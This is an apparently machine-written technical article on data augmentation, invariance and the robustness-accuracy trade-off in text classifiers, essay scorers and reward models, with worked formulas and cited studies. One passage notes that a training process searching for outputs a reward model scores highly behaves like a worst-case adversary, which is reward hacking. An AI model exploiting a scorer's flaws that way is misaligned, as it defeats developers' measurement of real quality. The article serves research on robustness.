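# Data augmentation for invariance in text models, and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy

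## Models that score text, and how their accuracy and robustness are measured

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples to a model's training data, with a rule assigning each copy's label. In text models, it is used to train for either invariance or sensitivity. Invariance means that the model's output stays the same when the input changes in a given way. For example, replacing "film" with "movie" in a review shouldn't turn a positive verdict negative. Sensitivity means that the output changes when a change to the input alters the right answer. A good essay on the wrong question should score badly, and Prompt Swap, an essay-scoring method from 2023, aims for this by pairing training essays with questions they don't answer. Either kind of training may also change the model's accuracy on unaltered text. In some settings that accuracy falls, though researchers disagree about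 whether it has to.

Computers have scored essays since Project Essay Grade in the 1960s. Such a scorer takes a prompt, which is a question or instruction, and a response, which is the text it judges. The response may be an essay, a short exam answer or the output of a language model. A model that scores language model outputs is a reward model if developers use its scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. Some classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative, have no separate prompt.

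### Training and spurious features

A text model of this kind is a function $f_\theta(p, r)$ that takes a prompt $p$ and a response $r$ and returns a label or a score. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, of which there may be billions. Developers start from $n$ examples that people have already labelled, and look for the $\theta$ that makes the average error on them small:

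$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(p_i, r_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the human label and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from that label. For scores, the loss is often the squared difference between the two. A model can lower this average by using any property of the text that helps predict the labels, whether or not the human markers based their labels on it.

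If most of the high-scoring essays in a training set are long, a model that only counts words will predict the scores fairly well, and training can produce a model that does something close to this. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, since padding an essay makes it longer without making it better.

ASAP, the standard public dataset for essay scoring, contains 12,976 student essays on eight prompts, each scored by two human raters. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that uses only an essay's length, rescaled to the score range. The paper measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which weights each disagreement by the square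 of the gap between the two scores. On a sample of 1,199 essays, agreement between the two human raters was 0.769. The length baseline reached 0.523, and the best of four small language models, which scored from written instructions without any training on the essays, reached 0.388.

*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) distinguishes tasks where text length is informative, such as identifying a text's author, from those where it is an artefact of data collection. The study found that language models can learn this artefact from examples in their input, even when the classes differ in length by as few as three tokens (words or pieces of words).

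A correlation between length and score also does not prove that a scorer rewards length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for each judge. Yet one language model's answers averaged about 230 characters and another's about 520, and their mean scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 respectively. Within a question, longer answers scored higher because they covered more of the rubric's criteria.

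The same caution applies to a comparison in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026). On a successor to ASAP, word count correlated at 0.71 with human scores and at 0.47 with scores from the language model Llama-3.1-70B. Kucia et al. interpret this as the model being less swayed by length than people are. But longer essays in that collection may really be better, and the model may miss part of what the extra words add. Correlations alone can't settle this. A more direct test is to change an essay's length while holding its quality fixed and see whether the score changes.

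### Accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs

Write $x$ for the whole input, prompt and response together. Standard accuracy is the share of $m$ ordinary test inputs on which the model is right:

$$A_{\text{std}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is computed the same way, but on altered inputs $t(x_i)$, where $t$ is some change to the text.

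In a hypothetical example, a model passes every essay of more than 300 words and fails the rest. An editor changes the length of each of ten test essays without adding or removing any points, so the correct labels stay the same.

| Essay | Right label | Original: words | Original: output | Rewrite: words | Rewrite: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 420 | pass | 340 | pass |
| 2 | pass | 390 | pass | 310 | pass |
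| 3 | pass | 350 | pass | 260 | fail (wrong) |
| 4 | pass | 360 | pass | 270 | fail (wrong) |
| 5 | pass | 330 | pass | 240 | fail (wrong) |
| 6 | fail | 120 | fail | 210 | fail |
| 7 | fail | 220 | fail | 330 | pass (wrong) |
| 8 | fail | 240 | fail | 350 | pass (wrong) |
| 9 | fail | 260 | fail | 380 | pass (wrong) |
| 10 | fail | 340 | pass (wrong) | 290 | fail |

The model is right on nine of the ten original essays, a standard accuracy of 90%, but on only four of the ten rewrites. This drop can't be predicted from the standard accuracy, because longer essays are nearly always better among the originals.

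Essay 10 shows how accuracy on altered inputs differs from stability. The model's output changes from wrong to right when the essay is rewritten, which raises accuracy on rewrites but lowers stability. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, defines the two quantities separately, as the probability that the output on the altered input matches the true class and the probability that it matches the output on the original. In the table, the first is 4 in 10 and the second is 3 in 10. A model that passed every essay would never change its output, but it would be right half the time.

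All of this assumes that the change is label-preserving, meaning that it does not alter the correct label. If it does, the copy needs a new label before anyone can count errors on it.

### Worst case and average

There is usually more than one way to alter a text. Let $T$ be the set of allowed changes, including the option of changing nothing. Average robust accuracy gives each change in the set equal weight, while worst-case robust accuracy gives credit for an input only if the model is right under every allowed change:

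$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{t \in T}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

If the allowed versions of each essay in the table are the original and the rewrite, the model is right on 13 of 20 texts, so its average robust accuracy is 65%. It is right on both versions of only three of the ten essays (1, 2 and 6), so its worst-case robust accuracy is 30%.

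*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions, each asked in its original wording and in several paraphrases. Average accuracy over the wordings typically stayed within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, but the share of questions that a model got right in every wording was well below both. Errors can cancel out in an average, as on essay 10. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on the TruthfulQA benchmark both on the original wordings and by majority vote across paraphrases. Yet for 23.1% of the questions, the verdict on its original answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority verdict.

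*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed list of changes to whole benchmarks and found that typos and stray characters can lower scores more than paraphrase does. Under the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or altered spacing, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points on average over six multiple-choice tests, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost 9.3. The largest loss from paraphrase was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. These figures are based on the change that was most harmful to a benchmark as a whole. The true worst-case score, based on the most harmful change for each question, would be lower still.

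Word substitutions can produce too many variants of a text to check them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word of a film review to be replaced by any of a few similar words, which gives the median review in their IMDB data $10^{31}$ variants. They therefore computed upper and lower bounds on worst-case robust accuracy. The upper bound is the model's accuracy against a search algorithm that looks for variants the model gets wrong, since the search may miss some. For the lower bound, they computed, layer by layer, a range containing every value the network could produce under any allowed substitution, and counted the reviews for which every value in the final range gave the right answer. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network (a type that reads text through short sliding windows), the lower bound was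 0.1% and the upper bound was 7.9%.

In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the clearest example of how far worst-case and average robustness can differ. They tested BERT, a widely used language model, trained on the same film reviews and with a standard accuracy of 92.3%. For 1,000 reviews that BERT classified correctly, they searched for synonym substitutions that would cause an error and found them for 899, typically changing four or five words. They then tested 5,000 random synonym variants of each review. For 90.7% of reviews, BERT still classified more than nine in ten variants correctly, so harmful combinations exist for most reviews but are usually rare.

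*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure between average-case and worst-case accuracy. It counts an input as an error only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of randomly drawn changes lead to a wrong output. BERT scores about 91% on this measure when $\rho$ is 0.1, and its score falls towards the worst-case figure as $\rho$ goes to zero. Which measure matters depends on where the changes come from. Ordinary typing errors are closer to random draws. Changes made by a student looking for a loophole are closer to the worst case, as are those found by a training process that searches for outputs a reward model scores highly.

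### What a trade-off claims

A trade-off between robustness and accuracy is a property of the whole set of models that one could train for a task with the available data and methods. The poor results on rewrites of one model, the word counter in the table, are therefore not enough to establish a trade-off. Let $S(a)$ be the best standard accuracy of any model in the set whose robust accuracy is at least $a$. $S(a)$ can never rise as $a$ rises, since a stricter requirement leaves fewer models to choose from. There is a trade-off if $S(a)$ falls beyond some point, so that no one model is best on both measures. For example, there would be a trade-off if the best rival to the word counter got eight originals and eight rewrites right, but if another model got nine of each right, the word counter would simply be a poor model.

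In Jia and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, training against the upper bound on worst-case loss raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the search attack from 7.9% to 75.0%, but lowered its standard accuracy from 89% to 81%. Part of that drop may have been avoidable, because the robust network reached only 86% accuracy on its own training reviews, and the training method may have fitted the data poorly.

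The idea of a trade-off came to text from image classification. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) consider small changes to an image's pixels, up to a limit $\varepsilon$. When they trained models on full image datasets against the worst such change, accuracy on unaltered images fell as $\varepsilon$ grew. They also proved that, for one artificial data distribution, robustness inevitably comes with some loss of accuracy. The size of a change is a workable guide to whether it is harmless in this setting, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a faint change to every pixel.

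Words are discrete, so a substitution cannot be made fainter, and a single edit can reverse the meaning of a text, as when "the plot is good" becomes "the plot is not good". Substitutions that look harmless one at a time can also add up to a change in meaning. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as the same word, where neighbours are the closest entries in a list designed to keep opposites apart. Chains of neighbours then linked 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They instead allowed each word to be replaced only once, by a word close to the original.

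Researchers who work with text therefore have to check that their changes are harmless, and these checks can be wrong. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. Of the cases checked, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with two automatic tests, then asked people whether about 1,250 pairs of questions asked the same thing. Agreement ranged from 92% to 98% depending on the dataset. A little of the instability they measured may therefore come from paraphrases that changed the question, although a stricter check did not change their conclusions.

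## Changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not

Deleting "not" from a film review can reverse its verdict without changing its subject. The deletion can therefore change the right answer for a model that classifies sentiment, but not for one that sorts texts by subject. Few edits leave the right answer unchanged for every task, so calling a model invariant means little without specifying both the change and the task.

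### Definitions

Let $O(x)$ be the right answer for an input $x$ on a given task. Researchers call $O$ the labelling oracle, and in practice it stands for the judgement of careful human readers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, also let it return a "garbage" value for inputs that have no right answer, such as a picture that no longer looks like any digit. A change $t$ is label-preserving on $x$ if $O(t(x)) = O(x)$. For a model $f$:

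$$\text{invariance to } t \text{ on } x:\quad f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

$$\text{sensitivity to } t \text{ on } x:\quad f(t(x)) \neq f(x) \ \text{ where } \ O(t(x)) \neq O(x)$$

Both definitions compare the model's output with its own earlier output, so neither guarantees a right answer, but testers don't need labelled data to make the comparison. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) use it for two kinds of test in *Beyond Accuracy*. An invariance test makes a label-preserving change and expects the same output. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect and checks that the output moves the right way, or at least doesn't move the wrong way. For example, they added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of these tests in 2019. It also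 failed 20.8% of invariance tests that replaced one place name with another. Tolerances like the 0.1 are useful for any model that outputs scores, since a score may move slightly after almost any edit.

A model that always answers correctly is invariant to some changes in its input and sensitive to others. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this selective invariance. They argue that many trade-offs in machine learning, including the one between robustness and accuracy, come from incompatible requirements for which changes a model should ignore.

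### Four cases and two errors

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, divide changes into those that should alter a model's output and those that should not. Combining this with what the model does gives four cases:

| | The right answer stays the same | The right answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The output stays the same** | Invariance, as intended | Overstability |
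| **The output changes** | Oversensitivity | Sensitivity, as intended |

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found both errors in one BERT model, on the same pair of questions. The model classified pairs of Quora questions as duplicates or not. It correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a close paraphrase. When "digital" became "digitized", it showed oversensitivity by switching to "not duplicate" with 92% confidence. When "difference" became "sameness", it showed overstability by still answering "duplicate", and its confidence rose from 92% to 98%.

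These errors have several names. Chen and colleagues call the inputs that expose them "fickle" and "obstinate" examples, and Tramèr and colleagues call these inputs sensitivity-based and invariance-based. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) call overstability "undersensitivity" in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*.

The same mistake can count as oversensitivity or overstability, depending on which two texts one compares. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence said that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The model's answer changed from John Elway to Jeff Dean. If one compares the passage with and without the added sentence, this is oversensitivity, because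 an irrelevant addition changed the output. Jia and Liang class it as overstability, because the model treated the distractor like a sentence that answered the question. Across sixteen models, such sentences lowered the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75% to 36%.

Testing for only one of the errors can be misleading. Niu and Bansal studied a system in which two chatbots talk to each other to find the one entry that their databases share. Paraphrases, grammar mistakes and even negations barely affected its success. Further tests with random words showed that the system ignored everything in the messages except the names of database entries, so it would have done very well on a test of invariance to rewording alone.

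### Hard examples

Even for sentiment, deleting "not" doesn't always change the right answer. "This aircraft is not private" is neutral with or without the word, and in a long review one negation may not affect the overall verdict. Whether the label should change therefore depends on the text as well as on the change and the task.

Correcting the spelling in a short science answer should not change a score for content. It should raise a score for writing if the marking scheme covers spelling, though it is harder to say by how much. But some corrections affect content too. If a student writes "meitosis", an editor has to choose between "mitosis" and "meiosis", and that choice may decide whether the answer is right.

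Whether a change in word order should alter the answer depends on the task and on which words move. Niu and Bansal swap neighbouring words, as in "I don't want to you go", and treat this as a change that a chatbot should ignore. A complete shuffle usually leaves enough words to identify a text's topic. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) includes a method that shuffles together all the words of two texts and still labels the result with both topics. Essay scoring is different. Expert raters told Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, that shuffled essays should score lower, but the automatic scores barely changed. Even a single swap can change the meaning, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?"

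Pairing an essay with a different question changes the prompt but not the essay. A score for grammar should stay the same, but a score that depends on relevance should usually fall to the bottom of the scale, unless the two questions overlap enough for the essay to answer both. A model that takes only the essay as input can't adjust its score to the new question.

Researchers who generate changes automatically can check by hand how often the right answer changed. Welbl and colleagues altered questions about a passage so that the passage no longer answered them, then looked for cases where BERT gave its old answer with even more confidence. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo". It gave the same answer, slightly more confidently, when the question named Robert Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline.

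For up to 95% of questions, replacing words with others of the same part of speech could produce a new question to which the model gave the same answer. But in a sample of these new questions, only 51% were valid. In another 15% the right answer hadn't changed, and the rest were ungrammatical or incoherent, like "Who built the monks?". Replacing names with other names produced valid questions more often, 84% of the time. The 95% figure therefore overstates how often the model was wrong, perhaps by a factor of two.

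### Rules for labelling altered copies

Data augmentation needs a label for every altered copy but is meant to avoid asking people for each one. Four rules for assigning these labels cover most of the methods discussed here. The first two apply to single responses and the last two to pairs of responses, which developers use to train reward models.

| Rule | Example | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
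| Keep the old label | Replace "film" with "movie" in a review | The change doesn't affect the right answer |
| Assign a label known in advance | Pair a good essay with the wrong question and score it zero | Every such copy deserves that label |
| Declare the on-topic response the winner | Compare a response to this prompt with a response to another | The on-topic response is at least acceptable |
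| Declare a tie | Compare two responses that both belong to other prompts | Neither happens to suit this prompt better |

Cho, Jang and Yoon (2023), in *Rubric-Specific Approach to Automated Essay Scoring with Augmentation Training*, use the first two rules. Their Prompt Swap gives a mismatched essay the lowest score, zero. They apply it only to essays with above-average scores, because a poor essay would score low on any question and so show little about relevance.

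Another of their methods, Response Distortion, scrambles part of an essay's word order. This would normally lower the score by an unknown amount, so in training they scramble only essays that already have the lowest score, including those whose score Prompt Swap has set to zero. Scrambling can't lower these scores any further, so the old label remains correct. When testing the model, they scramble essays of every quality and require only that the score falls.

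The rules for pairs come from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which mixes responses from different prompts to train a reward model. If both responses were written for the prompt, the human preference is kept. If only one was, it is labeled as preferred, and if neither was, the pair is labeled a tie. Liu and colleagues assume that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. The rule would give a bad label if the on-topic response were dangerous advice, for example.

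Other rules give less definite labels. When Niu and Bansal negate a request, the old reply is probably wrong, but they don't know the right one. They therefore train the model to make the old reply less likely after the negated request than after the original. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* joins two texts and divides the label between their classes in proportion to the length of each text.

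The choice of rule also limits the choice of training method. Consistency regularization, which penalises differences between a model's outputs for an input and its altered copy, usually suits only copies that keep their label. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, so the label must change. Penalising differences between the two outputs worked against the labels, and accuracy fell as the penalty increased.

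### What swapping the prompt teaches

Swapping the prompt normally trains a model to be sensitive to it. Suppose an essay scores 3 on its own prompt and 0 on another. A model that ignores the prompt must give both copies the same score $s$, for a total squared error of $(3-s)^2 + (0-s)^2$. This error is smallest at $s = 1.5$, where it equals 4.5. A model that uses the prompt can reduce the error to zero.

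The same training can also teach a model to ignore features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length and formatting. An essay is the same length whichever question it is paired with, so length can't explain why one copy scores 3 and the other 0. For reward models, Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset where the longer response is preferred 80% of the time. A model could reach 80% accuracy on it just by counting words. In the added pairs, an off-topic response loses or ties however long it is, which makes counting words less accurate.

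Liu and colleagues argue that this removes the influence of such features, but the labels alone don't guarantee it. A model could learn to check whether each response is on topic and, when both are, choose the longer one. That rule would fit the added pairs perfectly and be right on 80% of the original ones. Prompt swapping therefore makes length less useful to the model, but length still helps on the original pairs.

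### When invariance becomes a weakness

Tramèr and colleagues show that more invariance is not always safer, using image classifiers trained to ignore all changes below a certain size.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it should alter the answer. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters an image's correct label. Some harmless changes, such as shifting the whole picture slightly, may be larger than this. Training a model to ignore only changes smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ may therefore leave it oversensitive to the shift, while raising the limit above $\varepsilon^*$ teaches it to ignore a change that matters. A better measure of distance would solve this if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task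 itself, since one could then classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Text has the same problem, because a harmless paraphrase can change far more words than an edit that reverses the meaning.

#### A simple construction

Tramèr and colleagues also explain how a model can be too invariant and still do well on tests. In their artificial task, each input is a list of $d+2$ numbers that depend on a hidden value $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

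$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) \\ -z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad x_3, \dots, x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{d}},\, k\right)$$

The correct label is the sign of $x_1$, and the other numbers are only correlated with it. In the real world $k is large, for example 100, and $x_2$ agrees with the label just 50.5% of the time. Datasets tend to be tidier because their makers leave out unusual cases, which the construction represents by reducing $k$ to slightly more than 1. At $k = 1.02$, $x_2$ agrees with the label about 99% of the time, which makes it a strong spurious feature.

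A model that uses only $x_2$ is then about 99% accurate on the dataset. Its worst-case robust accuracy, the usual measure of robustness, is also about 99% for changes of up to 0.99, because $x_2$ is always $+1$ or $-1$ and no such change can reverse its sign. But $x_1$ is only half a unit from zero. If an input has $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, lowering $x_1$ to $-0.1$ changes the right label to $-1$, while the model's output stays at $+1$. This still counts as a success, because the measure compares the output with the label of the original input.

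Data augmentation can help by adding copies of the training examples that keep $x_1$ and the label but have random values for every other feature. Then $x_1$ is the only feature that still predicts the label. This method requires knowing in advance which features are irrelevant.

#### The experiment with handwritten digits

To test real models, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the original look more like it. One version changed as few pixels as possible. Another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand under each of these two constraints.

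Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The few-pixels version succeeded on 55% of images, changing about 26 pixels on average. The version with brightness limits succeeded on 21% of images at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. At the 0.4 limit, the handmade images succeeded 88% of the time.

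Every model that Tramèr and colleagues compared was 99% accurate on unaltered digits. On images altered so that people saw a different digit, the models designed for robustness did worse than an ordinary one. At the 0.3 limit, the ordinary network matched people's labels on 33% of these images, while a network trained against the worst changes of up to 0.3 matched none. These percentages come from a small number of images, but the pattern also held for the other attacks. Networks trained against larger changes also matched people's labels on the altered images less often.

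One network came with a proof that it was at least 87% accurate under any brightness change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that limit, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human judgement only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human judgement 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the right label.

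Adding rotated and shifted copies to the training data brought the robust networks closer to human judgement, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

#### The same effect in text

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. Their main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained BERT on copies of the training examples with random synonym substitutions. This reduced the success rate of synonym attacks, which test for oversensitivity, from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which replace one word with its opposite to test for overstability, rose from 56% to 63%, and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa, a related model. BERT's standard accuracy stayed at about 84%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the new weakness. Some antonyms don't change the right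 answer, so the absolute rates are uncertain, but the rates before and after training can be compared because the attack was the same.

More invariance to synonyms did not always have this drawback. Another method trained BERT on substitutions chosen to cause errors, which reduced the success rate of synonym attacks to 22% and left that of antonym attacks at about 57%. Chen and colleagues then trained BERT on both kinds of change, to keep its internal representation of a sentence close to that of a copy with synonyms substituted and far from that of a copy with antonyms substituted. Synonym attacks then succeeded 26% of the time and antonym attacks 34%, both well below the rates for ordinary training, and standard accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.7%. The model was still more vulnerable to synonym attacks than the one trained on synonyms alone.

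## How training on altered copies makes a model invariant

Training on altered copies makes a model invariant to a feature by removing the correlation between that feature and the label. If padded and shortened copies of each essay keep the original score, length no longer predicts the score in the training data, so relying on it doesn't improve the model's predictions there.

### The augmented loss

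Let $t$ be a random draw from a set $T$ of label-preserving changes. The augmented loss averages over the $n$ examples and over the changes:

$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Developers rarely compute this average in full. At each training step, they apply a random change to each example in a small batch, then adjust $\theta$ to reduce the loss on those copies. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, point out that these adjustments equal, on average, the adjustment that the full loss would give.

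For squared error, the loss on one example splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[(f(t(x)) - y)^2\big] = \big(\bar f(x) - y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]$$

Here $\bar f(x)$ is the model's average output over the versions of the text. If the output varies with length, replacing it with this average for every version leaves the first part the same and reduces the second to zero, so the invariant model has the lower loss. A similar argument applies to other common losses because they are convex, meaning that the loss of an average output is never more than the average loss.

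The argument assumes that all versions share a label and that the model is flexible enough to produce the averaged outputs. It also assumes that the random changes give the same mix of versions from any starting version. This last assumption fails, for example, if half of the training data is unaltered essays, because their lengths still help to predict their scores.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, reach a similar result by looking at correlations. Their example is a model that diagnoses patients from clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style predicts the diagnosis without determining it. If one could rewrite every note as each caregiver would have written it, keeping the diagnosis the same, each diagnosis would appear equally often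 in every style.

Feder and colleagues prove that the best classifier for such data ignores style. It also has the highest possible worst-case accuracy across hospitals that differ only in which caregivers see which patients. The proof assumes that the text reveals all the relevant medical content, whatever the style. If "comfortable" meant different things to different nurses, a model might still need the style to interpret the word.

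### An example with two features

Removing a feature can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let $y$ be an essay's quality, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's inputs are a rough measure of content, $x_1 = y + e_1$, and the essay's length in suitable units, $x_2 = y + e_2$. The noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent of $y$ and each other. The model predicts $y$ as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with weights trained to minimize the average squared error.

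Each feature has variance 2, and has covariance 1 with $y$ and with the other feature. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 2w_2 = 1,$$

so both weights are 1/3. Now replace length with an unrelated draw of the same variance in half the data, as if an editor had padded or cut those essays at random without affecting their quality. The covariances that involve length halve, and the equations become

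$$2w_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2 = 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}w_1 + 2w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The solution is $w_1 = 7/15$ and $w_2 = 2/15$. If the editor alters every essay, those covariances are zero, so $w_1 = 1/2$ and $w_2 = 0$.

For any pair of weights, the squared error is

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 \quad \text{on original essays},$$

$$(1 - w_1)^2 + w_1^2 + 2w_2^2 \quad \text{on essays with replaced lengths}.$$

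| Share of training essays with replaced length | Weight on content | Weight on length | Error on originals | Error with length replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Half | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| All | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Length was useful on the original essays because it gave a second, independent measure of quality. When noise makes the content measure too high, length is usually less inflated, so combining the two cancels some of the noise. This works even if length doesn't determine quality. Without length, no linear model can get the error on the original essays below 0.50, however much data it has.

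Ignoring length gives up information, but it gives a lower average error than the original weights if more than three-eighths of the essays the model will mark have artificially altered lengths.

### Consistency regularization and adversarial training

Consistency regularization adds its penalty on output differences to the augmented loss:

$$L_{\text{con}}(\theta) = L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_t\Big[D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(t(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

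The function $D$ measures the difference, for instance by squaring it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training instead replaces the average over changes with the worst case:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t \in T}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Suppose that an essay deserves a 3, and that three models score the original and three altered copies as follows:

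| Scores (original first) | Average squared error | Worst squared error | Average squared gap from the original's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2, 4, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The augmented loss is the same for all three models if it gives the four versions equal weight. Adversarial training favours the two models that never make a large error but does not distinguish between them. Only the consistency penalty favours the model that always outputs 2 over the one that alternates between 2 and 4.

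The consistency penalty doesn't use labels, so developers can apply it to unlabelled text. But a model that gives the same output for every text incurs no penalty, so developers combine the penalty with an ordinary loss. Adversarial training requires a search for the copy with the highest loss, which makes it especially vulnerable to mistakes in $T$. If one allowed change makes the label wrong, a model that judges the altered text correctly will have a high loss on it, so the search will tend to select that copy.

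In the two-feature example, consistency regularization reduces the model's reliance on length without requiring more altered essays. If half the essays have replaced lengths, adding the squared difference between outputs to the loss with $\lambda = 1$ lowers the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.04. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight on length approaches 0 and the other weight approaches 1/2.

Adversarial training can completely remove a model's reliance on length, even if the allowed changes are small. Suppose an adversary can shift $x_2$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. If the model's error on an essay is $r$, the largest squared error the adversary can cause is $(|r| + \varepsilon|w_2|)^2$. When the weight on length, $w_2$, is small, the adversary therefore increases the squared error roughly in proportion to that weight. If all the variables follow normal distributions, this increase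 outweighs the benefit of using length once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\sqrt{\pi}/2$, or about 0.89, which is less than two-thirds of length's standard deviation.

### Consistency when the label changes

For changes that alter the right answer, such as turning a 6 upside down, Huang and colleagues developed DAIR (data augmented loss invariant regularization, 2021), which compares losses instead of outputs. Writing $\ell$ for the loss on the original and $\tilde\ell$ for the loss on the copy, each with its own label, DAIR minimises

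$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde\ell + \lambda\big(\sqrt{\ell} - \sqrt{\tilde\ell}\,\big)^2.$$

A classifier's loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. If the loss is the same on the original image and the upside-down copy, the classifier gives "6" for the original the same probability as it gives "9" for the copy.

The square roots make the penalty milder early in training, when losses are large. For losses of 4 and 1, the penalty is 1, whereas the plain difference would be 3. For losses of 1 and 0, the penalty and the plain difference are both 1. The model can therefore learn the task before the penalty becomes important. In some of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a version with the plain difference did no better than random guessing when $\lambda$ was large.

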